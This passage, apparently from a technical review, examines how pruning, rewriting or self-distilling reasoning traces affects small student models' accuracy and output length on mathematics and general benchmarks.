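Lyu and colleagues then stopped self-information pruning from deleting numbers, operators and logical words such as "if". In the corrected figures, this protected version scored higher than LLMLingua-2 at every ratio, although they describe it as closing most of the gap. Part of the improvement may come from deleting less text, because the pruning rule applied only to the unprotected tokens. Even so, protected pruning at a target of 0.5 beat LLMLingua-2 at 0.7.

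Lyu and colleagues count a ratio as safe if the student keeps at least 90% of the accuracy it gets from raw traces, here at least 60.4%. They describe a plateau followed by a sharp drop. Step pruning with LLMLingua-2 fits this pattern: accuracy falls 5 points by a ratio of 0.7 and another 12 by 0.5. They tested only three ratios, so the position of the drop is uncertain. It comes much earlier for unprotected self-information. On general questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the same pruning at 0.5 lowered accuracy only from 35.4% to 32.7%.

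Students trained on long traces seemed to tolerate more pruning. On mathematics (MATH-500 plus two competition sets), their scores after pruning ranged from 22.0% to 30.2%, compared with 27.1% for raw traces, and more pruning did not mean lower scores. Lyu and colleagues conclude that long traces repeat their essential content. But the comparison does not include an untuned student, so it doesn't show how much the raw traces taught. If they taught little, pruning them could not have done much harm.

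### Do step scores agree on a shared backbone?

The three step scores led to fairly similar accuracy. Lyu and colleagues say this is because the scores keep the same important steps and differ only on peripheral ones. Their evidence is the Jaccard overlap between two scores, which is the number of steps that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps.

Large sets overlap a lot by chance. If two rules each keep a share $k$ of the steps, independently and at random, both keep a given step with probability $k^2$, and at least one keeps it with probability $2k - k^2$. The expected overlap is therefore about

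$$J = \frac{k^2}{2k - k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

For $k$ = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the overlaps expected by chance are 0.82, 0.54 and 0.33. The reported overlaps between LLMLingua-2 and entropy are 0.75, 0.53 and 0.36, so the two methods show little sign of agreement beyond chance.

The first figure is too low for two rules that each keep exactly 90% of the steps. Even if they deleted completely different steps, both rules would keep the same 80% of the steps, and the overlap would be 0.80. The rules must have deleted more than the 10% target, which is easy on short traces because removing one step out of seven removes 14%.

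The appendix gives the overlap between the deleted sets too, which makes it possible to estimate the real amount. Let $J_K$ and $J_D$ be the overlaps of the kept and deleted sets, $d$ the share of steps each rule deletes, and $c$ the share of one rule's deletions that the other also makes. Treating the averages as if they came from one long trace,

$$c = \frac{2J_D}{1+J_D}, \qquad d = \frac{1-J_K}{2 - c\,(1+J_K)}$$

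If the rules choose independently, $c$ should equal $d$.

| Target ratio | Kept overlap (chance) | Deleted overlap (chance) | Share deleted, $d$ | Shared deletions, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 (0.82) | 0.09 (0.05) | 15% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.53 (0.54) | 0.16 (0.18) | 30% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 (0.33) | 0.31 (0.33) | 47% | 47% |

The last two columns nearly match at every ratio. Self-information and LLMLingua-2 give similar results. Two rules that choose independently of each other will show a high overlap of kept steps and a low overlap of deleted steps whenever they keep most of the text, though Lyu and colleagues treat these as two separate findings.

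If the rules all kept a sizeable set of the same steps, these overlaps would be higher. Two rules that always kept the same 30% of steps and picked another 20% at random would have an overlap of 0.56, well above the reported 0.36. Entropy and self-information do keep mostly the same steps, with overlaps of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.78, which is unsurprising because both measure how predictable the text is to a language model.

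If agreement is near chance, the similar accuracies mean that the students learned about equally well from quite different selections of steps. Many steps seem interchangeable but not necessarily dispensable, because at a ratio of 0.5 all three rules lowered the students' mathematics scores by at least 17 points.

The scores may also be no better than chance at choosing which steps to prune. Lyu and colleagues did not test this directly by training a student on traces with randomly chosen steps removed. Other papers report mixed results. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), no entropy rule significantly beat random selection of sentences across several model families. With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME and at least half the text removed, random selection retained 78% to 90% of the full trace's performance. Pruning low-entropy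 sentences retained 40% to 79%, and pruning high-entropy ones 60% to 89%. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) reports that random pruning did worse than pruning low-entropy steps and better than pruning high-entropy ones, but that test used only 50 problems and one 7-billion-parameter model.

In Singh and Hakkani-Tür's experiments, student models performed poorly when trained on traces with heavy random token pruning, probably because removing random tokens breaks equations that step pruning leaves intact.

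### How far a rewrite may depart from the original

Lyu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the traces in four ways. The lightest only trims words within each step. The second may edit, delete and merge steps. The third keeps only key information, much as C3oT does, and the heaviest discards the original structure and writes a new solution from a template. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on short traces with a target ratio of 0.5.

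| Training traces | Text copied from the original (median) | Retained ratio | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | – | 1 | 67.1% | 35.4% |
| Words trimmed | 64% | 0.76 | 68.1% | 38.2% |
| Steps edited | 23% | 0.57 | 58.8% | 40.6% |
| Key information only | 12% | 0.61 | 58.0% | 22.9% |
| New text from template | 4% | – | 49.4% | 43.4% |

(The copied shares cover all target ratios.)

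Mathematics accuracy falls as the rewriting gets heavier, but the lightest method, word trimming, also removed much less text than its target. A fairer comparison takes the next two methods at a target of 0.7, where they kept 78% and 76% of the text. Their students scored 61.5% and 60.7%, about seven points below word trimming's. Heavier rewriting therefore seems harmful in itself, at least for this student and short traces. With long traces, students trained with the four methods scored between 20.9% and 23.9%, in no clear order.

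On general questions, the template produced the best student, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting removes noise. This explanation does not fit the fall to 22.9% with key information only. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave steadier results. Its general accuracy stayed within a point of the raw baseline for the first three methods, while its mathematics accuracy fell from 76.8% with word trimming to 71.7% with key information only.

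Griot and colleagues' medical results show that "general" is too broad a category, because rewriting hurt performance more in medicine than in science. Lyu and colleagues describe their split between mathematics and general questions as a practical simplification.

### From training length to output length

The next table gives inference token ratios on mathematics for Lyu and colleagues' main student, relative to the same model trained on raw traces. The target ratio is 0.5 throughout.

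| Shortening method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Step pruning, LLMLingua-2 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Step pruning, entropy | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Step pruning, self-information | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Words trimmed | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Steps edited | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Key information only | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| New text from template | 0.65 | 0.78 |

With short traces, step pruning roughly halved the output, as intended. With long traces, every student's outputs were longer than the target, and three of the four rewriting methods made outputs longer than training on raw traces did. Removing more text did not reliably shorten outputs. After step pruning with LLMLingua-2, the long-trace ratio was 0.70 at a target of 0.9, 0.85 at 0.7 and 0.72 at 0.5.

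Training on shorter traces does not always make a model write less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 21% more after training on traces token-pruned with LLMLingua-2 to a target of 0.7 than after training on raw short traces.

Qiao and colleagues had suggested that student models copy the frequency of checks in their training text. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar idea by making their step-pruning rules delete more or fewer reflective steps while keeping the total number of deletions fixed. Accuracy hardly changed, and output length changed in no consistent direction. At a ratio of 0.5, making the self-information rule delete more reflective steps raised the average output from 2,319 tokens to 2,555.

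Griot and colleagues' student models, by contrast, learned to reason briefly from long traces that had been shortened. Llama-70B's rewrites of the Qwen traces averaged 1,008 characters, and the students trained on them had median reasoning lengths of 1,004 to 1,085 characters. Several differences could explain this. These students trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, most started from base models that did not already reason at length, and the compressors cut the text to about a tenth of its original length instead of half.

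The form of the shortened text matters as well as its length. Each truncated trace had the same number of tokens as Ministral's rewrite for the same example. After full fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 148 reasoning tokens when trained on the rewrites and 316 when trained on the truncated traces. The rewrites show the student a complete short solution, while the truncated traces stop partway through a long one.

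## Why a model may not learn from a shortened trace

Griot and colleagues' compressors seem to have rarely corrupted the reasoning, yet students trained on raw traces still scored higher. A shortened trace can evidently give a reader the complete reasoning and still be poor training text. The two main explanations are that the student may be unable to do the necessary computation in so few tokens, and that the text may be so unlike the student's own writing that training on it damages abilities it already had.

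### Computation carried by written tokens

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before choosing the next token. Writing down an intermediate result eases this limit by giving the model another pass through its layers and by putting the result into the context, where later passes can use it without recomputing it.

In the example about Anna's coat, once the model has written that the first discount brings the price to $60, it only needs to take 10% off $60. A trace that goes straight from $80 to $54 is also correct, and a reader can easily fill in the missing number, but the model has to apply both discounts in the single prediction of "54".

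Suppose a model solves a problem in six steps and gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the answer, it succeeds with probability $0.98^6$, or 89%. Suppose it then trains on traces that merge each pair of steps into one. It now writes three harder steps and gets each one right 85% of the time, so it succeeds with probability $0.85^3$, or 61%. To match its original success rate, it would have to get each merged step right $0.98^2$, or 96%, of the time.

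Whether merging steps is worthwhile depends on how reliably the particular student model can do the merged step, and that can't be determined from the trace. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 solved short sums in half the steps and still got 99% of them right. The same model might do much worse on merged steps in a long derivation.

### Why merged steps are hard to learn

Training may fail to teach a model a merged step even if the model could do it. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difficulty using the order of an interaction. A value has an order-$r$ interaction with a set of $r$ inputs if it depends on their joint values but is independent of any smaller subset.

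Their example is the parity problem. Each input is +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is the product of some of the inputs, but the learner doesn't know which ones. With 16 inputs, 8 of which matter, a written solution multiplies them in pairs and then multiplies the results:

$$x_{17} = x_2 \cdot x_4, \qquad x_{18} = x_6 \cdot x_8, \qquad x_{21} = x_{17} \cdot x_{18}$$

and so on until a single number is left. If $x_2, x_4, x_6, x_8$ are 1, −1, −1 and 1, then $x_{17}$ and $x_{18}$ are both −1 and $x_{21}$ is 1. Knowing three of the four inputs doesn't help to predict $x_{21}$, because the fourth can still flip the sign. So $x_{21}$ has order 4 relative to the original inputs. Relative to $x_{17}$ and $x_{18}$, it has order 2.

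To learn the rule, the model has to discover which earlier tokens matter. Training adjusts its attention weights using gradients, and a relevant token can only stand out if its effect on the gradient is larger than the random noise from a limited number of examples. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer with one attention layer, that

$$\text{signal} = \Theta\left(m^{-r}\right), \qquad \text{noise} = O\left(\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/p)}{n}}\right)$$

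where $m$ is the length of the context, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $p$ is the probability that the bound on the noise fails. The symbols $\Theta$ and $O$ mean that constant factors are left out. For the signal to exceed the noise, the number of examples must grow as

$$n = \Omega\left(m^{2(r-1)} \log\frac{m}{p}\right)$$

For a fixed context length, the signal decays exponentially as the order rises. In the parity problem, each omitted product raises the order by one. Without constants and the logarithm, the number of examples required for a 20-token context is $20^2 = 400$ at order 2 and $20^6 = 64$ million at order 4.

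Li and colleagues study models that replace written steps with hidden vectors. They show that two common ways of producing these vectors do not remove the difficulty, and they propose training the vectors to match the missing steps. Their work on vectors does not apply directly to shortened text, which has none, but the theorem about orders does, because it concerns any target whose intermediate values are missing from the context. In a shortened trace that states $x_{21}$ but omits $x_{17}$ and $x_{18}$, $x_{21}$ is such a target.

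The theorem also suggests that deleting filler should help, because removing tokens that play no part in the calculation makes $m$ smaller and leaves $r$ unchanged. At order 2, cutting the context from 200 tokens to 100 reduces the number of examples required from 40,000 to 10,000. If the cut also removes one product that a later step uses, the order rises to 3 and the number required rises to 100 million. This fits the earlier results on token pruning, where most of the harm seemed to come from losing numbers and operators.

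These numbers are not realistic estimates for an actual student. Parity is close to a worst case, since in ordinary arithmetic, knowing some of the inputs usually gives some information about the result. Large models also have dozens of layers, so they can compute $x_{17}$ in one layer and use it in a later one, and they don't start learning from nothing. Some steps are easy to skip. For example, Li and colleagues note that a model can associate the Louvre with Europe without first naming the city and the country.

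### Removing steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught GPT-2 Small, a very small model with 117 million parameters, to do long multiplication without writing out the steps. They first trained it to write the steps out, then deleted them a few tokens at a time and continued training after each deletion.

For 12 × 34, the model first learned to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer "8 0 4". The digits are in reverse order, so this means 48 + 360 = 408. In the next stage the first 8 disappears from the training examples, then the 4, and so on until only the answer is left. At training step $t$, the loss for a trace with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_k$ is

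$$-\log P_\theta\left(a,\, z_{1+\min(s(t),\,k)}, \dots, z_k \mid x\right), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

where $x$ is the problem, $a$ is the answer, $T$ is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens removed per pass. If $s(t)$ reaches $k$, no trace tokens remain.

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues did two things to stabilise training. They reset the optimizer's stored statistics whenever they removed another token. In about 2% of cases, they also removed more tokens than the schedule required, which gave the model some practice at the next stage.

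The table compares gradual removal with training on full written steps and with training on answers alone.

| Model and task | Written steps | Answers only | Gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4-digit multiplication | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B), GSM8K | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 68% | 38% | 51% |

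The written solution to a 9-digit multiplication has about 246 tokens. By the end of training, GPT-2 Small wrote none of them and answered 11 times as fast. The network therefore had enough capacity to multiply without writing out the steps, but training on answers alone never taught it to. This supports Li and colleagues' view that much of the difficulty lies in learning.

Removing tokens gradually gives a student two advantages over training on short traces from the start. When a token is removed, the student has just been predicting it, so its layers probably already compute that value or something close to it. The remaining steps also still depend on the missing value, so training the student to predict them reinforces that computation.

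On 7-digit multiplication, removing 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 lowered accuracy. Removing tokens from the end of the trace first also lowered it.

The method has had this success only on multiplication, where Deng and colleagues had 808,000 training examples in a fixed format. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer multiply accurately once every step was removed, although it kept over 70% accuracy with enough steps removed to make it four times as fast. The GSM8K traces were only about 20 tokens long to begin with, and removing them lowered accuracy by 17 points for Mistral-7B and 43 points for Phi-3.

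Most shortening methods don't train the student on gradually shorter traces. Yan and colleagues' MACC shortens each trace over several rounds, but the student never trains on the intermediate versions. Liu and colleagues' step-skipping experiments come closer, because the new solutions were only one or two steps shorter and the training ran over several rounds. None of the studies above trained a student on successively shorter versions of long reasoning traces, so it is unclear whether this would help.

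### Training on text the student would not write

Even a shortened trace that is easy to compute may be unlike anything the student would write. Edited traces are off-policy, and the fine-tuning loss responds most strongly to the unfamiliar parts. If the student gives the next token in the trace probability $p$, the loss pushes up that token's logit in proportion to $1-p$. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a push 99 times as large as one with probability 0.99.

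In a trace the student wrote itself, most tokens are already fairly likely, so the weight updates are small. In an edited trace, the largest updates tend to come where text was cut. For instance, when a program deletes the correction from the trace about Anna's change, the student has to predict 54 right after working out 52. Learning such jumps changes weights that the student also uses for other tasks, so it can lose abilities that the training data never covered. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

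A common measure of how far training has moved a model is the KL divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities $q$ and $p$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two sets are identical. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models forgot more when fine-tuning moved them further from the original model by this measure. Its own method resamples the training text to make it more like what the student would write.

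A second mismatch appears at test time, when the student continues from its own text. Suppose it departs from the short style with a probability of 1% at each token. The chance that it stays in that style for 500 tokens is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. Almost every answer of that length will therefore contain a context that the training examples did not prepare the student for, and it may then write as it did before fine-tuning or get stuck.

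### A failed attempt at fine-tuning

In September 2026, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, described students that did get stuck. The main part of the paper is about reinforcement learning, but an appendix reports the researchers' earlier attempts to fine-tune on shortened traces. They selected text by its normalised log-probability:

$$\mathrm{NormLP}_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

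Here $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$, and $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole response. A low score means the token was unusually hard for the model to predict, and the filter marks such text for removal. This is the opposite of pruning by self-information, which keeps the surprising tokens.

Zeng and colleagues applied the filter to about 26,000 traces from Phi-4-Reasoning and 30,000 from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report average compression ratios of 0.375 and 0.291, which are probably the fractions of the traces that the filter kept. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on each set.

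The table gives the results on three benchmarks. OlympiadBench consists of 675 olympiad-level problems. The last column also includes 83 problems from another competition.

| Student | Training traces | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | All 1,288 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (untuned) | 30.0% | 92.0% | 55.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | None, reasoning switched off | 20.0% | 85.0% | 49.0% | 62.9% |
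| Qwen3-4B | Shortened Phi | 3.3% | 58.2% | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shortened Qwen | 3.3% | 42.0% | 16.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (untuned) | 33.3% | 89.2% | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shortened Phi | 13.3% | 60.2% | 26.4% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shortened Qwen | 6.7% | 48.2% | 21.5% | 31.8% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 44 points. Zeng and colleagues give a range of 33 to 51, but they average the untuned models' scores over the four benchmarks and the students' scores over all questions. The untuned models' outputs also averaged 8,728 and 9,244 tokens, so those runs must have had a higher limit than the students' 8,192. The table instead uses results from elsewhere in the paper, where the untuned models had the same limit as the students, and averages every row over all questions.

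The students trained on Qwen traces saved few tokens, if any. They averaged 7,258 and 6,127 tokens, while the untuned models averaged roughly 6,000 at the same limit. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3-4B saved far more, reducing the average to 1,943 tokens while keeping accuracy well above that of any fine-tuned student.

Many of the wrong answers were loops. After training on the shortened Qwen traces, Qwen3-4B correctly worked out that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220 and those of 220 add up to 284, then alternated between the two facts until it reached the length limit. On another problem, the same model wrote 6.25 − 0.25 instead of 6.25 − 0.49 and repeated the expression 286 times. In other wrong answers, the model made an error and didn't correct it. After training on the shortened Phi traces, Qwen3-8B incorrectly added up the divisors of 220 to get 234 and gave that as its answer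 without checking. The filter had removed over 90% of the words that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "actually", from the training traces.

The loops also made the students' confidence misleading. In the untuned models, the share of an answer's tokens with above-average log-probability correlated weakly with correctness (about +0.3). After fine-tuning, the correlation was between −0.40 and −0.53, because repeated text is easy to predict. A filter that favours predictable text would therefore rate many of these failed answers highly.

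Zeng and colleagues argue that the failure is structural and that better training settings would not fix it. They list six causes, including a loss that weights every token equally and a fixed set of training traces. But both are true of nearly all supervised fine-tuning, and Griot and colleagues' student models lost only a few points under the same conditions. The causes specific to the filter are more convincing. It deletes corrections, doesn't distinguish useful hesitation from useless repetition, and joins passages that no model would have written together.

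The experiment didn't include a student trained on the same traces before filtering, so it can't show how much of the loss came from shortening. Imitating a different model may have caused some of it. The Qwen traces were also poor data, since 71% of them opened with a stock phrase about the question being complex and 18% had no marked final answer. But these faults don't explain all of the loss, because students trained on the Phi traces, which had almost none of them, still lost about 30 points.

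### A model as its own concise teacher

If unfamiliar text is the problem, the student could train on text it writes itself. Shortest-correct selection does this, but on long traces it often saved few tokens or none. On-policy self-distillation adds a second source of information, which is how the same model would continue if it were trying to be brief. *CRISP* (2026), published in March, uses the following procedure:

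1. The student receives a plain problem and writes a trace.
2. A copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the problem with an instruction to be concise. It writes nothing of its own. A program feeds it the student's trace and records its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the KL divergence between the two, added up along the student's own trace $y$:

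$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the instruction and $\bar\theta$ are the teacher's parameters, which stay fixed during each update. Suppose the student has just found the answer. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "Wait" and 0.4 to finishing, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at that position is $0.6\ln 3 + 0.4\ln 0.5 = 0.38$, so training makes "Wait" less likely. In the middle of a calculation, both will usually be nearly certain of the next number, and the divergence is close to zero. The loss therefore leaves most of the student's reasoning alone and acts mainly where brevity makes a difference.

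The method does not need correct answers because it never filters traces. An earlier version, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), put the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. A teacher given the answer may favour reasoning that assumes it, a risk also seen in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

The next table gives *CRISP*'s results after training on about 3,200 problems. Each cell shows accuracy, with the token ratio relative to the untuned model in brackets. The uniform instruction is to be direct on every problem. The cautious instruction adds that the model should not cut necessary steps on hard problems.

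| Model | Teacher's instruction | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untuned | 95.7% (1) | 76.2% (1) | 70.4% (1) | 61.5% (1) |
| Qwen3-8B | Cautious | 95.7% (0.68) | 75.0% (0.83) | 65.8% (0.83) | 58.3% (0.83) |
| Qwen3-8B | Uniform | 95.7% (0.43) | 72.9% (0.67) | 58.8% (0.72) | 58.5% (0.64) |
| Qwen3-14B | Untuned | 93.0% (1) | 75.0% (1) | 69.2% (1) | 62.2% (1) |
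| Qwen3-14B | Cautious | 95.2% (0.65) | 75.0% (0.80) | 67.1% (0.83) | 62.0% (0.79) |
| Qwen3-14B | Uniform | 96.3% (0.44) | 73.8% (0.63) | 62.9% (0.68) | 61.9% (0.60) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Untuned | 71.3% (1) | 33.3% (1) | 25.0% (1) | 47.0% (1) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Cautious | 79.8% (0.77) | 42.1% (1.03) | 26.2% (1.00) | 46.7% (0.93) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Uniform | 82.1% (0.68) | 39.2% (0.94) | 27.1% (0.93) | 48.3% (0.90) |

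On MATH-500, the uniform instruction more than halved the length of the Qwen models' outputs without reducing accuracy. Results were worse on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-8B lost 11.6 points. The scores average eight attempts at each problem, so this loss is probably more than random variation between attempts. Qwen3-8B also lost about three points on GPQA Diamond, so the method preserved general ability slightly less well than the paper claims. The gains for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are large, but its outputs on AIME became almost no shorter.

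### How far self-distillation can go

A fixed teacher can only make the student as brief as the instruction makes the teacher. With a fixed teacher, Qwen3-8B used 18% fewer tokens on MATH-500. To increase the reduction, *CRISP* replaces the teacher with a copy of the current student every 50 training steps. The new teacher already writes less, and the instruction shortens its output further.

Replacing the teacher too often can hurt accuracy. Replacing it every 10 steps shortened outputs on MATH-500 by 64%, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 76.2% to 49.6%. Replacing it after every step made training collapse. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 60.8%, and outputs became longer than before. Reversing the two arguments of the KL divergence also made training collapse, within about 100 steps. The standard version weights each token by the student's probabilities, which keeps the updates on text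 the student writes.

Zeng and colleagues saw similar collapses in reinforcement learning, which is also on-policy. Two small models trained normally until their average trace was about 1.6 times shorter than at the start, then fell into endless repetition. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this length marks the minimum computation the problems require. But in their main results, one of those models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, produces outputs 2.8 times shorter and loses only 3.5 points of accuracy, so the limit must also depend on how the model is trained.

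*CRISP* offers two theoretical arguments for its safety, and neither is very reassuring. One is a bound on the accuracy lost relative to the concise teacher:

$$\text{loss in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the KL divergence that remains after training, summed over the whole trace. With an average of only 0.001 per token, a trace of 4,000 tokens has $\epsilon = 4$, and the bound allows a loss of 141 percentage points. For long traces it therefore guarantees nothing.

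The other argument assumes that every token has the same small chance of introducing an error, so fewer tokens mean fewer errors. This would imply that an empty trace is best. It also ignores the effect of merging steps, which lowered the success rate from 89% to 61% in the six-step example. For Qwen3-14B with the uniform instruction, the assumption predicts that accuracy on MATH-500 would rise from 93.0% to $0.930^{0.44}$, or 97%, close to the actual 96.3%. On the 2025 AIME, it predicts a nine-point rise to 78%, but accuracy fell by six points.

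### Choosing which beginnings to train on

On-policy training also has a weakness, because the student learns only from positions it reaches, and a wordy student mostly reaches positions in the middle of wordy traces. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (July 2026), a refinement of on-policy training, argues that earlier methods focused on the teacher or the weight of each token and too little on the prefixes, the partial traces that the student learns to continue.

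Some of *CRISP*'s results support this. Limiting the student's training traces to their first 1,000 tokens still saved 30% of tokens on MATH-500, nearly as much as the usual limit of 8,000. With a limit of 30,000, the model saved less on the 2024 AIME and lost 6.5 points of accuracy, compared with about one point at the usual limit. The extra text apparently contained little worth learning from.

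*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), also from July, changes the training signal instead. A fixed teacher scores each token the student writes under two prompts, one encouraging little effort and one encouraging a lot. The difference between the two log-probabilities determines whether training makes the token more or less likely. This should separate wordiness from the teacher's other habits, which appear under both prompts and cancel out. The paper reports much shorter outputs without a loss of accuracy on nine benchmarks that combine text and images.

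*Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a method that falls between self-distillation and trace rewriting. The student writes the traces and a larger model condenses them, so the training text is based on the student's own attempts, but the final wording is the larger model's. According to the paper, this works better than either purely on-policy or purely off-policy distillation.

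### Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning

None of the *CRISP* results above includes a student fine-tuned on fixed short traces, so they can't show that the student is protected because it writes its own training text. *Masked Self-Distillation* compares two students more directly. It hides part of a teacher's trace and trains one student on the remaining text with ordinary fine-tuning. The other student writes its own traces and learns from the teacher through the same KL loss that CRISP uses.

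Fine-tuning on the partial traces did not consistently teach the student to write less, while on-policy training produced shorter answers and generalised better. The difference was clearest when the whole trace was hidden. In that case, the fine-tuned student did well on problems like those in its training set, but its accuracy dropped substantially on other kinds. This is evidence against ordinary fine-tuning, but the two students differed both in who wrote their training text and in the loss, and either difference could explain the result.

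*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) independently varies who writes the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate when distilling a strong model into a weaker one. On-policy text didn't consistently lead to higher final accuracy or less forgetting than off-policy text. The study tested skill transfer rather than shortening, but its results weaken the general claim that off-policy text causes forgetting. According to *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), self-distillation is powerful but fragile, and it doesn't automatically make the small, conservative updates of on-policy reinforcement learning.

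On-policy training is also slower. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026), models learned facts from Wikipedia articles. Off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens as on-policy training needed, although on-policy training eventually reached a higher accuracy. The training signal on the student's own text was strong for the first few tokens and then faded.

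*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports one exception to its negative findings. On harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, students trained on their own text did consistently better, whichever direction of the KL divergence was used.

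## What happens on hard problems

A problem is hard for a model if the model's first attempt usually fails. A trace that ends in the right answer then contains approaches that failed, signs that they were failing, and decisions to try something else, as well as the solution. If a developer deletes the failed approaches, the remaining text leads straight to the answer, but a student model that imitates it has to pick the right approach before it has any evidence for that choice. The fourth claim behind shortened training, that it works on hard problems as well as on easy ones, depends on whether students can make that choice.

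### A three-line solution and the search behind it

The difference is easy to count in the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, where the player combines four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024) gives an example with the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18. The solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18.

There are six ways to choose the first pair of numbers and six operations for each pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which makes 36 possible first steps. There are 18 possible steps with three numbers left and 6 with two left, so the total is 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. (Gandhi and colleagues count only four operations per pair, which would give 1,152.) Of the 3,888 sequences, 40 work out this same sum, 74 + 24 − 36 − 44, in some order, so someone who chose every step at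 random would find it about 1% of the time.

Starting with 74 + 24 works only because 36 + 44 makes 80, which the player works out a line later, and nothing in the question points to that first step. A student model trained on three-line solutions can learn rules of thumb for the first step, but those solutions don't show what to do when the rules fail.

The same paper includes a search record for this puzzle. The search program tries five first steps, then five continuations of each, and then finds 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. It performs 31 operations, and its solution uses three. Keeping only those three would give a retained ratio of about 0.1, counted in operations, close to the ratio Griot and colleagues' compressors reached. The successful branch happened to be the first one tried at both levels, so the other 28 operations were unnecessary in hindsight, but nothing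 distinguished that branch from the others when the program tried them.

### Training on searches or on solutions

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 puzzles with four numbers each and used 12 simple search strategies to produce search records for them. They trained one small model, with 250 million parameters, from scratch on the search records, and another on direct solutions to the same puzzles. Only 57% of the search records end in a solution, but they kept the failed ones in the training set. On puzzles with new combinations of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% and the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%.

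The comparison somewhat favours the model trained to search. Both models received the same number of training updates, but search records are much longer, so the search model probably trained on far more text. It also tries many combinations within one answer, while the other model tries only one. A fairer comparison would let the other model use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts, which are easy to check in this game. If its attempts at a puzzle were independent, at least one of three would be correct 59% of the time. They are probably far from independent, because the model will tend to fail on the same puzzles every time, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

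A search record can also be shortened and still keep some of its dead ends. Records for puzzles with five numbers can run to 60,000 tokens, but the models could handle only 4,096. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues therefore used search programs that skip unpromising branches, which shortens the records but somewhat reduces performance.

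Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own correct searches for three rounds, as in STaR. It solved about 5% more of the puzzles and examined fewer combinations in its correct answers. The searches became shorter without any editing because the model had learned to search better.

### A search that students could not learn

Keeping the search in the trace does not guarantee that a student model will learn it. In June 2026, Patel's *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* described a series of failed attempts. Patel wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle, turned the programs' steps into traces, and used LoRA to train a 30-billion-parameter model on them. On four tasks that need only rules or direct calculation, the model solved at least 99% of new puzzles.

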